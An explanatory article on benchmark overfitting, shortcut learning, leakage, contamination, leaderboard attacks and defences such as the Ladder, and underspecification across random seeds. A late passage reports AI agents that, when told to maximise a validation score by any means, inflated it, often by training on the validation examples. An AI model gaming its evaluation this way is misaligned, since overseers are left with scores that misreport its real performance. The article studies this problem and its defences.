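# Overfitting, underspecification and shortcut learning: why machine-learning benchmark results fail on new data

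## What a benchmark score measures and how it can be too high

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and metric that researchers use to score and rank models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a learning problem that states what the model has to predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models by score. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model has to name the digit in each image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard MNIST as more or less solved.

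The format goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded artificial intelligence research whose leaders promised translation and object recognition within a few years and came nowhere near delivering them. After funding cuts, DARPA's staff needed a way to check for progress, so they chose concrete prediction problems with public training data and unseen evaluation data. Medicine, meteorology and sociology now have benchmarks of this type too.

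People use a benchmark score to predict how well a model will do on new cases. The score is too high if the model does worse on new data of the kind it is claimed to handle.

### Training data, test data and sample size

Developers fit a model to a training set and score it on a test set (or holdout), a group of examples that they keep out of training. They do this because a model can score well on its training examples and still fail on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a program that stores every training image with its label and looks up the answer. The program scores 100% on the training set but can only guess the label of a new image.

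Researchers usually obtain a test set by splitting one collection of examples at random. The training and test examples then come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same probabilities. Statisticians call such a test "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed". In real use, the data seldom come from the same distribution as the training examples. When a hospital buys a new scanner, or a bank starts lending in another country, the model receives data unlike its training data. Any such difference is called a distribution shift.

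Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a score is a fair estimate of performance on the whole distribution only if the test data are independent of the models, the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough examples.

The more examples a test set has, the more precisely it measures accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n random examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5/√n. With 2,500 examples, that maximum is one percentage point. With 10,000 examples, the size of many popular test sets, it is half a point, so the measured accuracy is within one point of the true accuracy with roughly 95% confidence. That confidence level relies on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which is stricter and holds for any n, requires about 15,000 examples to rule out, at the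 same confidence, a deviation of more than one point in a given direction. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. High accuracies can be measured more precisely: at 95% accuracy, 10,000 examples give a margin of about 0.4 points. Even so, Dive into Deep Learning remarks that thousands of applied papers a year make a big deal of improvements of one point or less.

The margin accounts only for chance in the selection of test examples. It assumes that the developers fixed the model before anyone looked at a test score. It doesn't guarantee performance on data from another distribution or show how the model arrives at its answers.

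### How a model can pass with the wrong rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a small experiment that shows why it matters how a network reaches its answers. They trained a standard three-layer neural network to tell stars from moons in simple images that each contained one or the other. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to the level of random guessing. It had learned to classify the objects by their position rather than their shape.

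Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules, a decision rule being any way of assigning an output to an input. They arrange the rules in four classes, each inside the one before:

- All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer star if the image contains a white pixel" fails even on the training images, since moons contain white pixels too.
- Training solutions, which give the right answers on the training set. The program that memorises labels belongs here, and it fails on any image it has not stored.
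- I.i.d. test solutions, which also give the right answers on new images from the same source. At least three rules qualify for the stars and moons: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller.
- Intended solutions, which keep working when the data change in ways that ought not to matter. Random object sizes defeat the pixel-counting rule and new positions defeat the location rule. Only the shape rule survives both.

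A larger i.i.d. test set does not help to choose among shape, location and pixel count, because all three rules get the same score on it. Ten million more images with the same layout would only narrow the margin of error around that score. The training data also fit all three rules, so any preference for shape has to come from the designer. The designer could, for instance, pick a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. According to Geirhos and colleagues, such a network could not take the location shortcut.

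One weakness of the taxonomy is that it depends on which solution counts as intended, which its authors concede "is clearly in the eye of the beholder". A machine that only ever had to sort stars and moons in those four corners would not need the shape rule, so somebody has to decide which changes in the data are relevant before calling a rule a shortcut. That is easy for stars and moons, but nobody can write down the intended rule for diagnosing a disease or answering a legal question, which is why machine learning is used for such tasks. The best available substitute for the rule is a set of tests on changed data.

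### Seven names for what goes wrong

Overfitting means fitting details of particular examples that do not recur in new ones. The memorising program is the extreme case. An ordinary i.i.d. test reveals overfitting to the training set, because the training score stays high while the test score drops, so this kind of overfitting does not by itself inflate a benchmark result.

Adaptive overfitting is overfitting to the test set through repeated use. A developer scores a model, changes it in light of the score, and scores it again. The later models then depend on the test examples, even if none of them trained on one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a closed feedback loop between practitioner and test set, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) warns that reusing a holdout set in this way can easily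 lead to overfitting to it. This can also happen across a whole research field when researchers adopt the methods that did well on last year's leaderboard.

A pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained and validated model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. These models may behave very differently in use, as they found in applications from medical imaging to genomics. The developer picks one of the models without being able to tell from its test performance how it will behave in use.

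A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the i.i.d. test but fails when an incidental cue changes, such as location in the star-and-moon images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers generally use the terms "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behavior" informally. The last is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. A dataset in which cows nearly always stand on grass makes a shortcut possible, but a model has taken it only if its answers depend on the grass.

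Leakage is information available in training or testing that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give several examples. Duplicate records can appear in both the training and test sets. One study predicted hypertension from inputs that included the use of anti-hypertensive drugs. Another made a claim about new patients but put samples from the same patients in both sets.

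Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions, which a search for exact copies can miss. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) illustrate the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. They define contamination more broadly, as answer-related information that reaches a system by any route other than the ability being tested, including a search for the answers during the test. They count five such routes and find that a private test set closes one. The training data may still include, for example, the documents from which the examiners wrote the questions.

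Researcher degrees of freedom are the many defensible choices that researchers can make after seeing a study's results. The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn introduced the term in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments in which no effect existed, and let an imaginary researcher pick between two outcome measures, add participants, adjust for gender and drop a condition. At least one analysis was significant in 61% of the samples, compared with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. They attribute the behaviour to ambiguity and the wish for a result, and say that malice is not the cause. In machine learning, the equivalent choices include which datasets, metrics and training runs to report, and how much effort to spend on the baseline (the simpler or older method that a new one is compared with).

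These terms describe different things. A shortcut is a property of a model, and an experimenter can look for one in a single trained network by moving the stars. Underspecification is a property of a pipeline. Inspecting one model does not reveal it, because it depends on which other models the same procedure could have produced. A degree of freedom is a property of a study, and the published comparison between models can be unsound even if every model is sound. Leakage and contamination are faults in the data or in how someone split it. Adaptive overfitting is a relation between a model and one test set, so a model can be overfitted to one benchmark and not to another.

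The literature does not always keep these categories separate. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes the gradual fitting of a field's methods to a popular benchmark as "effectively contaminating" it, although this is adaptive overfitting. Another case is harder to classify. A pneumonia detector did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise particular hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues present this as a shortcut, while Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage through a biased test sample and acknowledge that earlier work did not use "leakage" for sampling bias. "Shortcut" is probably the better label. In a clearer case of leakage, the model learns from a drug record that exists only because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so the record is missing when the model has to make its prediction. The marks of a hospital are still on the scan at that point,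 but at a new hospital they are no longer associated with the same rate of disease.

### Splitting the gap between an old and a new score

Suppose that somebody collects a new test set for an old benchmark and a model does worse on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who did this for two image benchmarks, split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution behind it, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution. Writing acc for the model's accuracy on each,

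acc(S) − acc(S′) = (acc(S) − acc(D)) + (acc(D) − acc(D′)) + (acc(D′) − acc(S′)).

The difference acc(S) − acc(D) is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old score overstates accuracy on the old distribution. The difference acc(D) − acc(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two sources. The difference acc(D′) − acc(S′) is the sampling gap, which comes from chance in which examples were drawn for the new test set. The identity holds for any values because acc(D) and acc(D′) cancel. Recht and colleagues write it in error rates, which reverses the signs, and call the last part the generalization gap.

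In an invented example, a model scores 90% on the old test set and 80% on the new one. Its accuracy is 88% on the whole of the old distribution and 80.5% on the whole of the new one. The ten-point drop then consists of an adaptivity gap of 2 points, a distribution gap of 7.5 and a sampling gap of 0.5. If the model's accuracy on the old distribution were 82% instead, the adaptivity gap would be 8 points and the distribution gap 1.5, but both published scores would be the same.

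Nobody can observe accuracy on a whole distribution, so we cannot tell which of these explanations is correct from one model's scores on the old and new test sets. The sampling gap is easier to limit, because with 10,000 new examples it stays within about one percentage point at 95% confidence and two at 99.99%. To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues tested many models from a decade of research. They reasoned that if adaptive overfitting were the main cause, later models would show smaller gains on the new data than on the old test set, because they came from more rounds of tuning on the old set.

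Adaptive overfitting widens the adaptivity gap by definition. Contamination with the test questions, which amounts to training on the test set, also widens it, as do duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets. Running a model ten times and reporting the best test score widens it too, because part of that score is good luck on S. The identity does not cover other choices a researcher can make, such as tuning a baseline badly, which makes a new method look better by comparison without raising its score.

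Shortcuts contribute to the distribution gap, but only when the relevant cue differs between D and D′. Underspecification makes that gap vary between models, so two models from one pipeline can have the same score on S and lose very different amounts on S′. Leakage through an illegitimate input, such as the hypertension drugs, may produce no gap, because the model does equally well on a new dataset that has the same column. It also does equally well if the new collectors reproduced the cue behind a shortcut or wrote new questions from documents in the training data. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence that a score is sound than a large gap is that it is unsound.

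Inflated scores can still rank models correctly if all the models lose about the same amount on new data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that benchmarks have reliably produced rankings, but that absolute scores do not carry over even between similar datasets. It makes an exception for models trained on large crawls of the internet, because each was trained on an unknown amount of material resembling the test. A worse model may therefore rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

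### What different kinds of evidence can isolate

Mathematical theory covers only the adaptivity gap, showing how large it could become after a given number of looks at the test set, whatever developers do in practice. Researchers use controlled experiments to investigate causes inside the model and the pipeline. They can retrain a model and change only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They then apply a stress test, which checks one required behaviour that the i.i.d. test does not. Since the data and the design are the same, differences between the runs come from the pipeline. Researchers can also remove or reverse a single cue to see whether a model depends on it, but only for cues they have thought of.

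Rebuilt test sets measure the total gap on real benchmarks and, with enough models, allow an estimate of its parts. Studies that hold the data fixed and vary the analyst's decisions isolate the effect of researcher degrees of freedom. Reviews of published papers establish how common leakage is in a field, but they seldom show how far a given score would fall without it. External validation tests a finished model on data from a place, time or group not used to build it. This comes closest to what a user wants to know, but it cannot separate the causes because patients, equipment and record-keeping all change at once. In audits of language-model benchmarks, outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, so they have to infer contamination from how the model behaves.

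## What theory says about reusing a test set

How far a test score can exceed a model's true accuracy depends on the size of the test set, the number of models that developers score on it, and how they use the scores. In the simplest case, a developer chooses all the models before scoring any of them on the test set, so the scores can't influence which models are tested.

### Picking the best from a fixed list

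For one model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the accuracy measured on n random examples differs from the true accuracy by more than ε, in either direction, to 2exp(−2nε²). With k models, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, 2k·exp(−2nε²). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

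ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the test scores of all k models are within ε of their true accuracies. The margin ε grows slowly with k because it depends on k only through a logarithm. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

These margins are upper limits, and the average inflation is smaller. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the highest score. Anything above 80% is luck. With 1,000 test examples, the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score is about 3.2 points too high. With 10,000 examples, the inflation is 1.0 point. With 1,000 examples, it is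 1.9 points for ten models and 4.1 for a thousand.

The same arithmetic applies when a company privately tests several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and publishes only the best result. The remedy is to choose the model using one set of examples and score it once on another.

### How a majority vote exploits the scores

The union bound requires a list of models that does not depend on the test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that breaks this condition. They had in mind competitions on Kaggle, a platform where competitors receive test inputs without the labels, submit a list of predicted labels and see its score. Suppose that the test set has 10,000 labels and that each is the result of a coin flip, so no method can predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. The attack then goes as follows:

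1. The attacker submits 1,000 random lists of zeros and ones. Each scores close to 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. The attacker keeps every list that scored at least 50% and flips all the answers in the others, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%. (Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead. Flipping them is a variant that makes use of every query.)
3. For each example, the attacker takes the majority answer across the 1,000 lists, and submits the result.

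After the second step, the lists are right on an average of 50.4% of the test examples, so an average of about 504 of the 1,000 lists have the correct label for a given example. That is four more than half, and the number of correct lists has a standard deviation of about 16. This expected lead of a quarter of a standard deviation makes the majority right about 60% of the time. The final submission therefore scores about 60% on the test set, but 50% on new coin flips.

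The average advantage of each list shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the test set grows. Adding up k lists multiplies the advantage by k but the random variation in the vote by only √k, so the gain over 50% is about 0.32√(k/n) when k is much smaller than n. With 4,000 queries instead of 1,000, the attacker would score about 69%. An attacker who discards the low-scoring lists would score about 57% with 1,000 queries.

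Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000, but its public score under Kaggle's scoring method was strongly inflated. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to prevent this. By their theorem, the attack still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

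Only the last of the 1,001 submissions depends on earlier scores, yet it gains ten points, while the union bound for 1,001 fixed models allows 2.3. The bound fails because the last submission could have been any of 2^1,000 lists, one for each pattern of keeping and flipping. Replacing k with 2^1,000 in the formula raises the margin to 18.7 points, and the attack stays within it. The margin must therefore account for every model the feedback could have led to, and there may be vastly more of these than anyone tested. One way to protect a test set is to reveal less feedback, which reduces the number of models it could lead to.

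### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example one percentage point, and the algorithm scores each submission on the test set. If the score exceeds the best released so far by more than η, the algorithm releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the competitor cannot tell whether the submission narrowly missed the threshold or fell far below it.

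Blum and Hardt's guarantee bounds the leaderboard error, which they define as the largest difference, at any point in the competition, between the released best score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. However competitors choose their submissions, the error after k submissions is, with high probability, at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). They prove this by counting the possible records of feedback. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, so a complete record needs only the rounds in which the score rose and the new values. This keeps the number of possible records small enough to apply a union bound over all the models they could lead to.

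The guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and the most favourable step size, the theorem allows an error of up to about 16 percentage points after a thousand submissions and 19 after a million. The guarantee is valuable because this bound grows slowly, whereas a million exact scores would let the majority vote recover practically all of the 10,000 labels. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(ln k/n), even for a list of models fixed in advance. They leave open whether a better algorithm could reach that limit.

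The Ladder did much better in their simulated attack than its guarantee requires. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by counting votes only from lists that set a new record. Each record makes the next one less likely, so the number of records grows only logarithmically with k, and the released score stayed within the range expected from chance. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) reports a similar simulation with 8,000 queries on 200 examples. The attacker succeeded in all 20 runs with exact scores and in none with the Ladder.

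This protection has little effect on an honest competition. Blum and Hardt recomputed the leaderboards of a Kaggle contest on photo quality from 1,785 real submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the data. Only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. However, the Ladder withholds the score of every model that fails to set a record, and a developer may need those scores to understand what went wrong.

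### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for analysts who want an answer to every query. A query is any quantity between 0 and 1 that one can average over examples, such as whether a model's answer is correct. The analyst has full access to the training set but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which handles each query like this:

1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
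2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the query has probably overfitted the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

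The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing any one example in the holdout hardly changes the probability of any set of answers. The majority vote works because each exact score depends slightly on every label. With enough noise, the analyst can still learn about the population but not about particular examples, and so cannot fit a model to them.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if the holdout is large enough, then with high probability all answers are within a chosen tolerance of the true values until the budget runs out. The total number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout, because queries that pass the check reveal little, but the number that overfit must stay below roughly the square of the holdout's size. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) says more simply that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number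 of holdout examples.

They tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout gave an estimate close to 50%, with an error of up to four points because of its threshold. When the researchers made 20 attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

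The settings in this experiment were looser than the proof requires. With the theorem's constants and a budget of ten, keeping 1,000 answers within ten points at 95% confidence takes about 17 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use. The guarantees for both defences therefore matter mainly for how they scale, and both defences did much better in experiments than guaranteed.

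### Why practice may be milder than the worst case

The majority-vote attack uses random guesses, but real models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories with 50,000 test images. Two models agreed on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on another 4.7%.

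Similar models' test scores tend to be too high or too low together, so testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a high score. In the earlier example, 100 models with 80% accuracy would agree on 68% of examples if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 85%, reporting the best score on 1,000 examples inflates accuracy by an average of 2.2 points instead of 3.2. For ImageNet, the ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models with 75.6% accuracy to be tested while keeping every score within one point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Mania and colleagues took similarity into account and could allow about four times as many.

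That calculation applies to a fixed list of models. When developers choose models based on earlier test scores, the corresponding theorem requires similarity among all the models they might have tested under any feedback, and a survey of published models cannot establish that. Mania and colleagues did find high similarity in an automated search that adapts to earlier results. Twenty networks it considered for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, agreed on about 97.5% of examples.

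A test set is harder to overfit when each question has more possible answers, because ruling out one of two answers reveals the correct one, while ruling out one of 1,000 reveals very little. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with m classes, an attacker without prior knowledge needs at least about m times as many queries to achieve the same gain, up to logarithmic factors. This holds as long as the number of queries is below roughly the number of test examples divided by m.

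Real attackers have prior knowledge. For example, an attacker can take an existing ImageNet model with 75% accuracy and choose between its top two labels for each image, which makes the task close to a two-class problem. The best such attack by Feldman and colleagues gained about three points with 5,000 queries. The coin-flip attack gains ten points with the same ratio of queries to examples. Benchmarks with yes-or-no answers get none of the protection that many classes provide, and four-option multiple-choice tests get little.

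Developers also usually try to build a good model, not to recover the test labels. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. They may see exact scores, but they don't use the extra digits.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI agent search for good models on eight datasets, using scores from a validation set, which serves here as the reused test set. A second agent received the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, or word pieces, but not the validation set. It came within 5% of the first agent's performance, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 models that had set a new best score. The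 first agent did at least as well on all eight datasets when it learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far as when it saw exact scores.

One-bit feedback also makes the possible records easy to count. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, including the first attempt, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence over all seven improvements, the union bound then gives a margin of 4.7 points for the seventh and 2.4 for the first. On the five classification datasets, the scores differed from those on unused data by at most 1.9 points. The bound assumes that the agent knows nothing else about the validation data, but Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may have seen parts of these public datasets in training.

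### When benchmarks report more than one score

The Ladder assumes a single ranking, but language model benchmarks often report separate results for several tasks, and users weight those tasks differently. Suppose three models are tested in turn on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% on both, and the third 90% and 10%. The first is best for someone who cares only about the first task, the second for someone who weights the tasks equally, and the third for someone who cares only about the second task. Each model sets a record under some weighting when it arrives, so revealing only record results would still reveal the results of all three.

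Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the number of clear records of this kind can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needed for a reliable leaderboard grows like ln k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is of the order of ln k, the required size grows like √k, as it does when an evaluator must answer every adaptive query accurately. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles ln k but multiplies √k by about 32.

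They also attacked four real language-model benchmarks, using stored answers to individual questions. Each submission was a random rule that sent each question to one of two language models, and the final submission combined the promising rules by majority vote. The attacker made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final submission came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with overall scores and 95.2% with task scores. It never came first on unused questions.

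This version of the Ladder revealed every new best score, however small the improvement, and its high rate of false winners with overall scores is a reason for caution about informal versions. On HELM Capabilities, a benchmark with five tasks, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners from 56% to 8.4% with overall scores, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. Allouah and Duchi conclude that although benchmarks with a single score have held up well, those with many may not.

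*VERSE* (2026), which concerns automated improvement of the code around a language model, measures feedback by how much each round adds to the logarithm of the number of possible feedback records. On m tasks, learning whether the result improved adds ln 2, a score adds at most ln(m + 1), and a list of the tasks whose outcome changed adds up to m·ln 3. For 100 tasks, these are 0.7, 4.6 and 110. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), which automated the search for code around a video model, found a larger gap between validation and unused data when the search received more feedback. The winning programs scored 3.7 points higher on the validation set than on unused data with the least feedback, and 5.5 points higher with the most, though the differences in accuracy on unused data were within the margin of error.

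An evaluator can also report only its decisions and make the statistical test strict enough to account for every possible history of decisions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the system proposes several changes, and the evaluator reveals only which one, if any, it accepted. In experiments with 200 rounds, none of the accepted changes was a false improvement, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods. Final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

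The test gets harder to pass as the number of possible histories grows. For example, an evaluator might compare two versions whose outcomes differ on 5% of 10,000 test tasks, with eight proposals a round and an overall error rate of 5%. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest improvement the evaluator can reliably detect is then about 0.8 points in the first round and 2.3 points in round 200, after five accepted changes.

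### What the bounds leave open

A worst-case bound holds however developers choose their models, so it does not show how they usually choose them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, even though the majority-vote attack was possible in principle. None of the explanations based on similarity, number of classes or cautious analysts implies that such results will continue if developers' incentives or methods change.

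Bertran and colleagues showed how much overfitting depends on behaviour by changing their agents' instructions and access to data. With neutral instructions and no direct access to the validation examples, the agents did not noticeably overfit. The researchers then gave them the examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

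Outsiders seldom know how many unpublished models developers scored on a real benchmark or which results influenced the next design. Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on new samples from the same population.

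## Experiments that retrain the same model with a different random seed

Even a test set that nobody has reused cannot distinguish between two models with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues measured how differently such models can behave. They ran training pipelines from computer vision, language processing, medicine and genomics many times each, with a change that no developer would consider a design decision, usually a new random seed. They checked that the models had practically the same score on an i.i.d. test, then ran stress tests on them. Some used data from another source, such as a new camera. Others compared accuracy across groups of patients, or changed one detail of an input to see whether the output changed. If the models differ much more on a stress test than on the i.i.d. test, the pipeline is underspecified in that respect.

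### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic that has only two unknown numbers. The first, β, is the number of people an infected person infects per day while everybody else is still susceptible. The second, D, is the average number of days a person stays infectious. In a population of N people, of whom S are susceptible and I are infected, the number infected changes at the rate

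dI/dt = βI·S/N − I/D.

The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the number infected grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately.

Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 a day, so that cases double about once a week. An infectious period of 7 days fits the data if β is 0.243, and a period of 28 days fits equally well if β is 0.136. Infections peak once the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R, where R = βD, because each infected person then infects only one other on average. The share of the population infected at that moment is

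1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

With D = 7, R is 1.7 and the peak is about 10% of the population. With D = 28, R is 3.8 and the peak is about 39%. A planner would need almost four times as many hospital beds in the second case. Holding out some early case counts as a test set would not help decide between the two.

In their version, D'Amour and colleagues fit both numbers by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. The resulting value of D depends on its starting value. Researchers would be able to identify the right value with another kind of information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

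### Image and language models

In their largest vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points across the copies. The researchers also tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains the same test images with artificial damage such as blur. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Chance errors on individual images cannot explain that spread, because if each model made its mistakes independently from image to image, 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at most.

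The effect was much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The standard deviation of accuracy there was about 0.2 points, most of which could be due to chance. The seed's effect therefore depended heavily on how the images had been changed. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, also report a similar pattern on damaged images for a far larger network pretrained on 300 million images. For this network, they varied the seed only during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task.

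For the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a model Google released in 2018, five times. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task, producing 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared a sentence about a nurse, for example, with the same sentence about a woman and about a man, and measured the gap between the two ratings. The researchers then correlated these gaps with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so some relied on gender stereotypes far more than others. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to behave alike, which shows that part of their behaviour was set during pretraining, a stage most developers leave to someone else.

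An earlier study found an even wider range. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. They then tested the models on sentence pairs designed so that simple rules give the wrong answer. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words, yet "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, but it varied this widely in only one of the test's six main categories. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five.

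The differences between these 100 models are systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups, one that makes some use of syntax and one that treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It cites earlier work which found that the groups occupy separate basins, meaning regions of low training error with higher error between them. Fine-tuning ends in one basin or the other depending on the seed, but the ordinary test score is nearly the same in both.

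### Medical and genetic models

Hospitals often use different equipment from that used to collect a model's training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar types. The team also compared the calibration of two of the models, which is how closely predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that refers patients whose predicted risk passes a threshold would refer different numbers depending on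 the seed.

Ten models that identified skin conditions from photographs had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied more. This evidence is weaker, because the score on a group one tenth the size of the test set has about 3.2 times as much random variation as the score on the whole set. Checks by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this noise explains part of the difference between skin types.

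D'Amour and colleagues also tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The records contain physiological signals, such as blood test results, and operational ones, such as the time of day or which tests the staff ordered. A model that relies on the operational signals may fail in a hospital with different routines. Altering these signals showed that models with different seeds and network components relied on them to different degrees, although the spread in overall performance widened only modestly.

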